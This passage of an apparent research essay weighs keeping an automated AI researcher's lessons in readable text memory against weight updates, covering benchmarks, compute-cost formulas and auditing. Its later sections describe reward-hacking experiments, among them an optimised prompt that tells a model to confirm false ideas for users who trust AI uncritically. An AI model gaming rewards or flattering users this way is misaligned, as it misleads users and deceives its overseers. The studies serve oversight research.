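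These records do not show that weight updates were necessary. The frozen gpt-oss-120b made 25,600 independent attempts at the Erdős problem, and the best reached 0.380906, which beat the earlier records. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that puts past attempts into the prompt, did worse, at 0.380965. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many attempts hit the limit on text length before the model had finished its answer. They left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original system. OpenEvolve's scores therefore understate what a well-managed text record could achieve.

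The ablations, which removed parts of the method one at a time, are more informative. They covered only the H100 kernel task and used the same number of attempts in each setting.

| Weight training | Starts from archived solutions | Best runtime (microseconds, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | Yes | 1,203 |
| Full objective, β held constant | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward only | Yes | 1,986 |
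| None (frozen model) | Yes | 2,061 |
| Full objective | No | 5,274 |
| None (frozen model) | No | 5,352 |

The archive made the largest difference, cutting the frozen model's best runtime from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds, while training without the archive barely helped. A readability requirement would allow the archive because it consists of program code that people can read. The requirement would rule out the further improvement from also training the model, which cut the runtime to 1,203 microseconds. On this task, the frozen agent's best kernel therefore took 71% longer to run than the trained agent's.

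The 71% figure is a poor estimate of the legibility tax in general. It comes from one run per setting on one task, and the frozen agent could reuse old solutions but kept no notes on why they had worked or failed. A fair test would replace the training with a good written memory and keep everything else the same.

### Replacing the training with two text memories

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, ran almost exactly this test. They took two systems that train a model during a search, TTT-Discover and the slightly older ThetaEvolve, and replaced the training with a text memory. ThetaEvolve improves a growing archive of programs. In each of 65 rounds, it picks 32 programs from the archive and the model writes 16 modified versions of each, so it also makes 512 attempts per round.

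Their replacement, Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), keeps two kinds of notes and updates both every two rounds.

Guideline Memory holds practical advice. The frozen model reads a summary of recent successes and failures and proposes up to three lessons, each with a trigger, an explanation and a concrete action. For example, one lesson explained that a random-number function rejects a data-type argument and gave the correct call. If a proposed lesson shares enough words with an existing one, TTME keeps the old wording and adds one to the lesson's recurrence count. It deletes any lesson that has not recurred for 20 rounds and keeps at most 24 lessons.

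Strategy Memory holds ideas. Whenever a modified program scores higher than the program it came from, the model compares the two and writes a note on the idea behind the change. One note advised averaging the gradients of positions that tie for the maximum instead of choosing one position arbitrarily. TTME groups notes that share an idea into a single entry, which lists the ways the search has applied the idea and the kind of program each way suits. Before the next attempts, the model picks an entry that might help the current program and turns it into specific instructions. Half of all attempts use these instructions, and the other half use only the guidelines, so the search keeps some freedom to find new ideas.

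TTME avoids some of the consolidation failures described in the previous section because it never rewrites its guidelines. It does rewrite strategy entries, under instructions to preserve every distinct way of applying an idea. But a run includes only about 25 to 32 updates, which may be too few for gradual damage to appear.

Liu and colleagues ran tests on five mathematical tasks. One is the Erdős problem. In three "autocorrelation" tasks, the goal is to find functions that tighten known bounds on how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. In the Hadamard task, the goal is to find a 29-by-29 grid of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

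| System and model | Task (better direction) | Neither method | Weight training | Text memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Erdős (lower) | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Autocorrelation 1 (lower) | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Autocorrelation 2 (higher) | 0.9448 | 0.9472 | 0.9492 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Erdős (lower) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
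| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Autocorrelation 1 (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Autocorrelation 2 (higher) | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B model | Autocorrelation 2 (higher) | 0.9474 | 0.9469 | 0.9481 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B model | Autocorrelation 3 (lower) | 1.5193 | 1.4930 | 1.4642 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B model | Hadamard (higher) | 0.5711 | 0.5764 | 0.5799 |

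Text memory did better in all nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues measured compute on three of the tasks, all with Qwen3-8B inside TTT-Discover. Memory needed 82.8 to 84.6% fewer FLOPs (arithmetic operations) than training, counting every model call to write and select notes. On the first autocorrelation task, memory reduced the running time, excluding evaluation, from 11.8 hours to 5.4.

But the margins are small. In two of the nine rows, the system with neither method did slightly better than the trained one, so differences of this size can arise without any learning. Nine wins out of nine are stronger evidence than any single margin, but they are not independent. Liu and colleagues took all the scores for weight training from the original papers rather than repeating the runs, and a small difference in set-up could have biased every comparison in the same direction. They also used one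 random seed for the ThetaEvolve tasks, whereas the earlier authors used three for their own frozen baseline. The models, with 8 billion and 120 billion parameters, were much smaller than the systems that leading developers use for research.

Another experiment is directly relevant to the legibility tax because it combined notes with weight updates. With Qwen3-8B, adding training to the text memory worsened results on both tasks tested. On the second autocorrelation task, the score fell from 0.9492 with memory alone to 0.9441 with both, about the same as with neither. A developer free to train the model would have done better using memory alone, so the measured tax on these two tasks is zero.

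This may not hold for better-designed combinations. In the combined system, the model being trained also wrote and selected the notes. Rewarding it for good programs may have made it worse at taking notes, which a developer could avoid by having a frozen copy of the model take them instead.

Both kinds of notes contributed, though unevenly. With gpt-oss-120b on the first autocorrelation task, removing Strategy Memory eliminated the whole gain, and removing Guideline Memory most of it. On the Erdős problem, either memory alone gave nearly the full benefit. Liu and colleagues also counted how often the search chose to build on a program that combined its parent's approach with an idea from another branch. On the second autocorrelation task, this happened in 24.7% of choices with memory and 18.6% with training. The model seems to reuse ideas across branches more easily when they are written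 down, perhaps because it can read about an idea instead of rediscovering it.

### Searching for better ways to train models

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose two problems much closer to the work of an AI laboratory than bounds and determinants are. The first was to improve the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, starting from standard GRPO. The second was to train a small language model to a fixed quality in less time. A model proposed ideas in plain language, and an automated system turned them into code and ran the experiments in parallel.

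One method of learning from the results used only text. In each round, the system put earlier ideas and their scores into the prompt. It asked the model for variations on the ideas that had beaten the starting point and for completely new ideas, gradually shifting towards variations. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the second task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, still far from the human record of 2.1 minutes.

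Claude 4.5 Sonnet achieved the 69.4%. It found in an early round that a simpler training objective worked better than GRPO in this set-up, and then tuned the settings. Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped improving early, while the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas. The written record seems to have helped, since GPT-5 did much better with it than when it proposed the same number of ideas without seeing earlier results.

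For learning in weights, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, using experimental results as rewards. Over 40 rounds, the average result of its ideas on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with failed experiments counted as zero, but the result of the best idea in each round showed no upward trend. On the second task, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes: replacing one normalisation method with another, and averaging the weights of successive checkpoints. These made up 51 of its 128 ideas per round at the start and 119 by the end. Its reasoning also became shorter. Longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas, which failed to run more often and so received no reward.

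An automated researcher with this habit would almost always propose safe experiments that reliably produce small gains. This is poor research judgment, but it would look like progress because the average reward would rise.

The study does not allow a fair comparison of learning in text with learning in weights, because frontier models did the text-guided search while a much smaller open model received the training. The training method was also poorly suited to discovery, since it maximised average reward and started every attempt from the same prompt, without the results of earlier experiments. In their kernel ablations, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this kind of training barely improved runtime, from 5,352 microseconds without training to 5,329 with it. The training in Si and colleagues' experiment may therefore have failed because of the kind of reinforcement learning used, and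 a method that rewards the best attempt and builds on earlier ones might do better.

### Training only the part that chooses what to try

Reinforcement learning on research tasks is also difficult because, if a small model both invents an idea and writes the code, a good idea with buggy code earns the same reward as a bad idea. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work between two models. A small "advisor" with 4 or 8 billion parameters proposes ideas, checks whether they are new, and selects one to test. A frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then writes the code. Only the advisor's weights change, so the training acts almost entirely on the choice of experiments.

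Yan and colleagues also changed how the advisor receives credit. Early in a search the attempts differ greatly, and comparing each with the group average is informative. Later, most attempts are slight variations on an already good solution. GRPO then divides tiny differences by a tiny standard deviation, which can turn measurement noise into large changes to the weights. PACEvolve++ therefore shifts gradually from the first kind of credit to a second:

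A_i = (1 − α) · A_i(average) + α · A_i(best of k)

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the search, after the method has put both kinds of credit on the same scale. The second kind looks at every possible subset of k attempts. An attempt earns credit only in the subsets where it is the best, in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. Take three attempts that score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.85, with k = 2. The best of them leads by 0.05 in one pair and by 0.04 in another, which averages to 0.03 over the three possible pairs. The middle attempt earns about 0.003, and the worst earns nothing.

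The tests covered three practical problems: balancing the load across the chips that run a large model, recommending short videos, and predicting the effects of combined protein mutations. Each experiment could take up to 10 minutes on the first problem and 20 on the others. Yan and colleagues compared the full system with a version that used the same search but no training. That version already had a substantial readable memory, including a store of past ideas and their test results.

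On load balancing, both versions reached the same near-optimal solution, so the performance tax was zero, but the notes-only version needed twice as many experiments as the one with a trained advisor. On the other two problems, the version with the advisor also finished with better solutions. When experiments are expensive, running more of them could matter more than the compute saved by not training, though the break-even point depends on prices, which the next section covers. Yan and colleagues could not afford to repeat any of the runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

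Yan and colleagues trained a model that only chose what to try, whereas Liu and colleagues replaced the training of a model that wrote whole programs. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether text memory beats training. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESSTTT*, compared these options in a single study.

Their system, HarnessTTT, also uses two models. A frozen "executor" tries to solve the problem, and a "proposer" writes the executor's harness, which consists of instructions, reusable procedures, software tools and control settings. For a problem about packing circles into a square, the proposer might write a tool that checks whether any circles overlap. HarnessTTT trains the proposer according to how well the executor does with each harness. The harness stays readable, but the proposer's learned judgment about which harnesses work is in its weights.

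Ma and colleagues used the results of each attempt in three ways: to train the executor, to train the proposer, or to inform a frozen proposer through text. They tested each method on the Erdős problem and the second autocorrelation task. After 128 model runs, counting both proposer and executor runs, the trained proposer reached 1.00 on the Erdős problem and 0.90 on the autocorrelation task, on a normalised scale where higher is better. The frozen proposer with text reached 0.34 and 0.41. Training the executor did worst, with 0.26 on the autocorrelation task and a score below the chart's range on the Erdős problem.

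Training the chooser beat text, which in turn beat training the solver. This order is consistent with both of the other studies. However, the comparison put solver training at a disadvantage, because the solver received only 320 attempts in total, compared with 25,600 in TTT-Discover. The text option was also fairly basic. After the first round, it added two calls to a frozen model that analysed the results. A fuller memory might have closed part of the gap with training the chooser.

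A broader comparison covered 13 tasks in mathematics, programming, computer systems, astronautics and biology. A frozen proposer that revised the harness through text improved on the initial harness in 12 tasks. Training the proposer improved results further in 11, made no difference in one and made them slightly worse in one. Some of these gains were large. On the Hadamard task, the score rose from 0.36 with the initial harness to 0.52 with text revisions and 0.92 with a trained proposer. On the Erdős problem, the bound fell from 0.457 to 0.396 and then to 0.381. All of these results came from single runs.

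The strict version of the readability requirement would forbid training the proposer or the advisor, so these two studies are the best evidence so far that the rule would put developers at a competitive disadvantage. Once written, though, a harness no longer depends on the proposer. Ma and colleagues gave harnesses developed with a 9-billion-parameter model to five other models and let each search for 48 steps. All five did better than with the initial harness, by 1.2 to 13.4 points. A developer who followed the rule could use such a harness but could not train a proposer to write new ones.

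### Judgment that carries over to a new project

Nearly all these experiments measure learning within a single problem. TTT-Discover trains a model only to solve one problem, not to get better at others. TTME's two memories are empty at the start of each run. An automated researcher in a laboratory would move from project to project, and its research judgment would be valuable mainly for improving the next project.

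The problems also come with an automatic score, usually one that rises smoothly as solutions improve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet handle problems where success is rare or all-or-nothing, or where no program can check the answer. Much research involves such problems. For example, an agent may have to decide whether a surprising result deserves a month of follow-up, with no score available the next day to show whether it chose correctly. Even where scores exist, they can be misleading, and Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas would still help with larger models or other data.

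One comparison in the HarnessTTT study tests learning across problems. Finch-9B is a version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned (trained further) on records of many earlier searches. When both models used the same OpenEvolve search, Finch did better than the original on 10 of 11 tasks. In circle packing, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii, Finch scored 1.94 and the original scored 1.17. This suggests that training can store a general skill at searching for solutions in a model's weights, although how general it is depends on how closely the training problems resembled the test tasks.

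HarnessTTT beat Finch-9B on all 11 tasks, by as much as 92%, using a frozen executor that had received none of Finch's special training. But it learned from each test problem while working on it, with up to 12,800 evaluations per problem. The result shows that practice on the problem at hand can help more than experience of other problems, but not whether that experience is better stored in text or in weights.

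Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, studied research judgment more directly. They gave a model a research goal and two competing methods, and asked it which would score higher on a given benchmark. For example, one pair compared a classical statistical method with a neural network for detecting cyberattacks in network traffic. They built 11,488 such pairs from published results, and put no idea in both the training set and the test set, so that the model could not succeed by remembering it.

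After training on the correct answers, an 8-billion-parameter model chose the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for a prompted GPT-5, a far larger model. Mule and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to other fields and to papers published from 2024 onwards. However, part of the improvement may have come from learning to give a usable answer rather than judge ideas. The paper gives the small model's accuracy before training as 20% in one place and 30% in another, both well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

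A second version of the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing and scored 71.35%, almost six points lower. This is a legibility tax in the older sense of the phrase, meaning the accuracy lost by making answers checkable. The gap might mean that some judgment about research is hard to put into words, but the two versions also received different training, which could explain it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, an earlier study from 2025 that mainly used GPT-4.1, also trained models with and without written reasoning. According to Mule and colleagues, it found that learning from self-written reasoning made predictions worse.

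These studies show that training can improve research judgment, and that a small trained model can beat a much larger prompted one. They do not show that the improvement has to be in the weights. Testing that would require letting GPT-5 learn from text, for example by searching the 10,619 training pairs for similar cases before each prediction. The 2025 study comes a little closer to such a test, because its models read the results of a literature search before they answered, but those models were also trained.

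Even the strict version of the readability requirement would permit most of this training, because the pairs came from other researchers' published papers. A developer could train good general judgment into a model before it ran any experiments, and the legibility tax would apply only to what the agent's own experience could add. This exemption will become less valuable as automated researchers produce more of the results worth learning from.

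To measure what remains, researchers could give two copies of an agent the records of the same 200 experiments, drawn from several projects. One copy would keep the records as text, and the other could also train on them, with the same total compute for each. Both would then rank proposed experiments for a project neither had seen. To find out which ranking was better, the researchers would have to run every proposed experiment, including those both copies advised against. This is affordable when experiments take minutes, but it would be very expensive for the large training runs on which frontier laboratories most need good judgment.

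## The compute price of carrying experience in text

A weight update takes compute once, when the developer trains the model, while readable memory takes compute every time the agent reads its notes, because a frozen model starts each call from scratch and must process the notes again. A call is one request to the model, and an agent may make a hundred in a single experiment. Writing and consolidating the notes takes further calls. Text therefore takes less total compute than training unless the agent will use a lesson very often.

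### The break-even number of calls

Let F be the cost of the update, m the number of tokens that the notes add to each call, and p the price per token. After N calls, reading the notes has cost N · m · p. This equals the cost of the update when

N* = F / (m · p)

Suppose the update costs $500, the notes take up 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) and tokens cost $1 per million. The notes then add one cent to each call, so they are cheaper than the update for the first 50,000 calls. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the notes are cheaper for the first 500,000 calls.

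The $500 is roughly the cost of a whole TTT-Discover run, and it overstates F because it covers 25,600 attempts at a problem as well as the training. An agent with frozen weights would also have to make attempts to have something to write down. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assumed an average of 3,000 tokens of prompt and 16,000 tokens of output per attempt on Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines that charges separately for reading prompts, generating text and training. At the rates that Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists for another open model, Inkling 2 Small, a run of this size would cost about $410 for generating text, at most $23 for reading prompts and about $730 for training. If the $500 divides in the same proportions, training accounts for a little over $300 of it, and the break-even at $1 per million tokens falls to about 31,000 calls.

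The simple formula also omits the cost of writing and consolidating the notes, W, and any extra cost per call of running the updated model, s. With these included, text costs W + N · m · p and training costs F + N · s, so

N* = (F − W) / (m · p − s)

When F is larger than W but s is larger than m · p, the update never pays for itself. (Neither formula counts the time of people who read the notes.)

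### Long prompts and repeated prompts

Long prompts take more computation partly because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. In the approximation that *UNREAL* (2026) uses, processing n tokens takes about

2Θn + 2Ldn²

arithmetic operations, where Θ is the number of weights, L the number of attention layers and d their width. The first term doubles when the text doubles, but the second quadruples. For a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers of width 4,096, the two terms are equal at about 60,000 tokens. Beyond that length, attention takes up most of the work.

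Customers see little of this because providers usually charge a flat rate per token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same per-token rate for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a doubled input price for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

Caching lowers the price of repeated text. When a model processes the notes, it computes intermediate results for each token. The provider can store these results and reuse them in the next call if the prompt begins with exactly the same text. The discounts are now very large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the current prices of each company's strongest public models. The table also includes Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model whose prices match the worked example.

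| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Break-even calls, new input | Break-even calls, cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 6,250 | 250,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 6,250 | 125,000 |

The break-even figures assume F = $500 and m = 10,000. These figures are too low for the two large models, which would cost far more to train than the open model that TTT-Discover used.

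The cached price applies only while the cache lasts, and storing text in the cache costs more than ordinary input. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep GPT-6.2 Astra's input in the cache for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. An agent that makes 20 calls in half an hour pays for one write and 19 reads, which averages $0.88 per million tokens, close to the $1 in the worked example. An agent that waits an hour for each training run to finish, and makes only one call in between, would gain nothing from the 30-minute cache.

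Rewriting notes also takes more compute than adding to them, because the model can reuse cached work only up to the first changed line. If the agent edits a line near the top of its file, the model must process everything after that line again at the full rate. Adding notes at the end keeps the earlier text in the cache. Frequent rewriting can also damage the notes.

### Reading only the relevant notes

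Retrieval lowers m, since the agent reads a few notes instead of all of them, but it may miss the one that matters. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) measured this trade-off for chatbots that answer questions about past conversations. One system gave the model the whole history, about 101,600 tokens. The other first extracted short facts, totaling about 2,900 tokens, and retrieved up to 20 of them for each question. Extraction cost about 4 cents per conversation, and each question cost about a tenth of a cent. Even with a 90% caching discount for the full history, the fact-based system became cheaper after about ten questions.

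It was also much less accurate. On two of the three tests, it answered 49% and 58% of questions correctly, compared with 82% and 93% for the full history. On the third, which tested knowledge of a user's stable habits and preferences, the gap was only 7 points. The tests covered personal facts rather than research lessons, so these numbers may not transfer to an automated researcher.

Retrieval doesn't always save money either, because the system that maintains the memory also makes model calls. In *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026), Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared three memory systems with resending the whole transcript over conversations of up to 400 turns. In one setting, the cheapest system saved money from the start, another after 82 turns and the third only after 356. In other settings the third never broke even, and it could cost up to 3.3 times as much as resending the transcript.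 Conversation length and message length predicted these costs poorly, with average errors of 18 to 69%, so a developer would have to measure W for its own system.

*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) reports a more favourable result for retrieval. Its system, GraphMemory, builds on ACE, which gives the model its whole playbook of lessons each time. GraphMemory stores the lessons as a network, linking those that may be useful together. A model reads an index of short keys, one per lesson, and picks up to six lessons. The system then follows links to related lessons, favouring links that have helped before, and stops at 12 lessons or 2,500 tokens.

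| Financial reasoning task and model | Accuracy before learning | ACE | GraphMemory | Reduction in test tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 85% | 81% | 92% |
| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 78% | 75% | 79% |

GraphMemory cut test tokens by 79 to 92%. Before rounding, its accuracy was 4.0 points lower than ACE's in the first row, 1.5 points higher in the second and 2.9 points lower in the third. These differences are large relative to the accuracy the notes had added. With Claude Haiku on FORMULA, GraphMemory lost about a quarter of ACE's gain. On FINER it lost the whole gain, so the agent did no better than with no memory. Farhat and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not repeat the runs.

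Caching would also reduce the money GraphMemory saves. ACE's playbook stays the same throughout a test, so a provider could bill most of it at a tenth of the usual rate. With caching, if the playbook filled its limit of 80,000 tokens, ACE's prompts would cost two or three times as much as GraphMemory's rather than about thirteen times. GraphMemory also took 1.8 times as long to answer each question, because it has to search first.

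The savings in building the memory are harder to dismiss. GraphMemory used 81 to 85% fewer tokens for this, and on FINER it reduced the estimated cost from $392 to $68. The higher figure is not far below the price of a whole TTT-Discover run, so W can be as important as F. (It includes answering the 1,000 practice questions, just as the $500 includes the attempts.)

For an automated researcher, a missed lesson may cost much more than the tokens saved. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens of records. At Claude Fable 5.2's cached price, it can read them all for 2 cents. Retrieving only the records that seem relevant would save nearly all of that, but if retrieval misses a warning about schedule changes, the agent may waste $50 on an experiment. Retrieval then saves money only if it causes fewer than one such mistake in 2,500 calls. A sensible agent would read everything when it chooses an experiment,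 then drop most of the records while it writes the code.

Better retrieval would help too. The skill with the most similar wording is often the wrong one, so *Memento-Skills* trains its retriever to predict which skill will lead to success. However, the strict version of the requirement would forbid training the retriever on the agent's own research.

### Serving many updated models

Weight updates also require extra computation when agents run, if those agents have learned different things. Developers often store an update as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside a frozen base model. An adapter for a model with 70 billion weights might occupy only 400 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model. But cached results depend on the weights that produced them, so agents with different adapters cannot share a cache, even when they read the same text.

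*ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) gives an example of 16 agents that read the same 32,000 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model. If each agent has its own adapter, each needs its own 4-gigabyte cache, or 64 gigabytes in total. In the paper's tests, throughput fell by about 90% as the number of simultaneous workflows, each with its own adapters, rose from one to eight. Copies of an agent that learns in text avoid this problem because they run on the same weights and can share the cache for any text their prompts have in common at the start.

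Wang and colleagues' system, ForkKV, recovers much of the loss. It keeps one shared cache for the base model and adds 64 megabytes for each adapter, which reduces the 64 gigabytes to about 5. Throughput was up to three times that of existing systems. The method is approximate because each adapter slightly changes the inputs to later layers, and it reduced accuracy by 1.6% on a test of tool use. *LRAgent* (2026) splits the cache in a similar way. Further progress would shrink this disadvantage of weight updates, and a laboratory can avoid it by training a single model on every agent's experience and using that model for all the agents, which brings s close to zero.

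Outside developers often have no choice but to keep lessons in text. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. A start-up that rents models on these terms gives up very little by keeping lessons in text. The requirement mainly restricts companies that own their models or use open ones.

### Short projects, large fleets and growing memories

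Our agent's 200 experiments, at 100 calls each, come to 20,000 calls. Even if its notes had been 10,000 tokens long from the first day, reading them would have cost $200 at $1 per million tokens, or $20 at the cached rate. For a project this short, text is cheaper than an update that costs $300 or $500. Liu and colleagues also found that text memory needed less than a fifth of the computation that test-time training did.

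Updates that took much less compute could reverse this. *GradMem* (2026) uses a few steps of training to compress a text into a small set of numerical memory tokens, which people cannot read. The method saved time over having GPT-2, a small early language model, read the full text each time, once the text had been read only about 64 times. The texts were at most 1,024 tokens long, so it is not yet known whether months of research records could be compressed with similarly little compute.

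A large fleet reaches the break-even point much sooner. If each of the about 30,000 agents that Reuters reported at Anthropic made one call a minute, the fleet would make 50,000 calls in 100 seconds. Training and testing a frontier model costs far more than $500. But if an update cost $1 million, the fleet would spend that much in less than 12 days by reading 10,000 tokens of shared notes on each call at Claude Fable 5.2's cached price.

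Reading the notes raises the fleet's bill by about 3% if each call also reads 100,000 cached tokens of code and earlier work and writes 1,000 tokens. Such a call costs about 6 cents without the notes, and the notes add 0.2 cents. A laboratory running its own models would pay less than these list prices, for the notes and for everything else.

The comparison also depends on how often the developer replaces its base model, because each replacement usually requires a new update. *RPMem* (2026) describes a memory stored in numerical form that needs about 247 GPU-hours of training for each new base model. With a new base model every week and 10,000 users, this memory used less computation than a text-based one only if each user asked more than 67 questions a day. With 100,000 users, the threshold fell to 4 questions a day because the training was shared among more people.

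Memory that grows changes the formula itself. If the notes lengthen by g tokens per call and the agent always reads all of them, the total cost of reading after N calls is about p · g · N² / 2. The break-even number becomes

N* = √(2F / (g · p))

Suppose our agent adds one 100-token note per experiment, so g = 1. With F = $500 and p = $1 per million tokens, the update becomes cheaper after about 32,000 calls, or 320 experiments. Cutting the token price to a tenth raises the break-even point only to 100,000 calls, because the notes keep accumulating.

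After 10,000 experiments, the notes would contain a million tokens, about as much as current models can read at once. Reading them in full on every call would cost about $50,000, even at the cached rate of $0.10. If the agent retrieved at most 2,500 tokens per call, those tokens would cost no more than $2,500 at the uncached rate of $1, plus the cost of searching an index that grows with every note. Weight updates would also need repeating, since each one captures only the lessons available at the time. If the 10,000 experiments took a year, monthly updates at $500 each would cost $6,000, more than retrieval but far less than rereading everything.

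## What auditors gain from readable records and what they still cannot see

A developer that accepts the competitive disadvantage of readable records makes it easier for people to find, understand and correct what an agent has learned. The records help an auditor a lot when she wants to remove a particular lesson, but much less when she wants to know why the agent acted as it did, because the notes are only one influence on a frozen model and the agent may not use them as written.

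### Four audit operations

Suppose our agent's lesson about learning-rate schedules is wrong because a bug in the evaluation code spoiled most of the repeated runs, and many of the 35 gains that seemed to vanish were real. An auditor would have to read the lesson, search for others that the same bug affected, edit them, and perhaps roll the agent back to an earlier state.

An auditor can read a lesson stored as text by opening the file. If the lesson is in the model's weights, she would need interpretability tools, which try to work out what a network's internal calculations represent. Otherwise she can only test the model's behaviour, for example by offering it hundreds of choices between experiments and noticing that it rarely picks a schedule change. The test would reveal the tendency but not the 40 experiments behind it, so she could not tell that a bug had caused it.

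Searching is harder than reading, especially in weights. In text, the auditor can search for every note that mentions the faulty evaluation code, or ask another model to flag notes that depend on it, though she may miss some because of their wording. Weights have no index, so she can only test for tendencies she has already thought of. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that interpretability will eventually help. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of sampling from an endless supply of prompts. But current methods describe a fixed model, and nobody has a mature way to follow such features while the model learns.

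Readable records differ most from weights in how easily they can be edited. The auditor can delete the note about schedules in a second. No system can yet delete one memory from a model's weights without affecting related knowledge, according to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and language models. If the developer instead trained our agent to propose schedule changes again, the agent might also lose its useful habit of repeating surprising results.

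Weights come closest to matching text in how easily a developer can undo changes. The developer can save a copy of the model before each update and restore it later, but restoring last month's copy discards everything the model has learned since, including the good lessons. With a version history of the notes, an auditor can reverse one change and keep the rest. She may still have to look for later notes that the bad one influenced, since most mistakes in the puzzle experiments seemed to spread that way.

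### An experiment with deliberately flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll tested reading and editing together in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They built three tasks with deliberate scoring flaws that a model could exploit to earn a high score, which is known as reward hacking. Models learned the tasks either by reinforcement learning, which changes weights, or by GEPA, which rewrites a prompt.

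- In Hinted MMLU, a model answered multiple-choice questions from a standard test. Half of the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded the model for following the hint.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. The scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical users.
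- In Word Chain, the model linked words through common phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticised its own chain. Another model read the criticism before grading the chain, so it paid to admit no faults.

Biddulph and Carroll checked whether GEPA's final prompts described the exploit and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In all three tasks, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently.

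One of the Targeted Sycophancy prompts instructed the model to look through the record of the user's past behaviour to see whether the user consulted doctors and lawyers or acted on advice without checking it, then to debunk the idea for users who consulted professionals and confirm it for those who acted without checking. Models that learned the task through reinforcement learning very rarely referred to the user's trust when they reasoned, and only sometimes admitted that they did not believe what they were telling the user.

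This comparison favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing. Hacking a coding task usually takes planning, so it tends to show up in the chain of thought. Automated researchers spend much of their time coding, and for that work readable memory may add little to what the chain of thought already shows. It may reveal more about how a model chooses what to try next, since the model could make that choice in an instant and never explain it.

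Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the passages that described hacking. Hacking became less frequent and the score under the flawed rule fell, while performance on what the researchers wanted generally rose. The deletion kept the prompts' good advice, such as how to find the right answer. There is no comparable way to remove hacking from a model that has learned the same mixture of hacks and good advice in its weights.

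In a few cases, deletion made hacking less common but did not stop it, because some text that encouraged it remained. One prompt still contained the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model more likely to copy a wrong answer from a hint that looked like such a script. Another still recommended technical words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader would notice such oddities, which is plausible for one prompt but less so for thousands of notes.

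They also concede that in two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This is evidence of a legibility tax, but its size is hard to interpret because the reward included gains from hacking, so some of the shortfall may reflect less effective cheating rather than worse work. Showing GEPA examples from a "teacher" model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. The strict version of the readability requirement would rule out such a teacher if its training used the agent's own research.

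A second study, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), shows that readable prompts can reveal strategies nobody was looking for. It used GEPA to optimise the prompts of models that could request information through a designated channel. The optimised prompts of two models contained rules for predicting the answer from visible features of the task, so those models could succeed without using the channel.

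### Why safety tests go out of date

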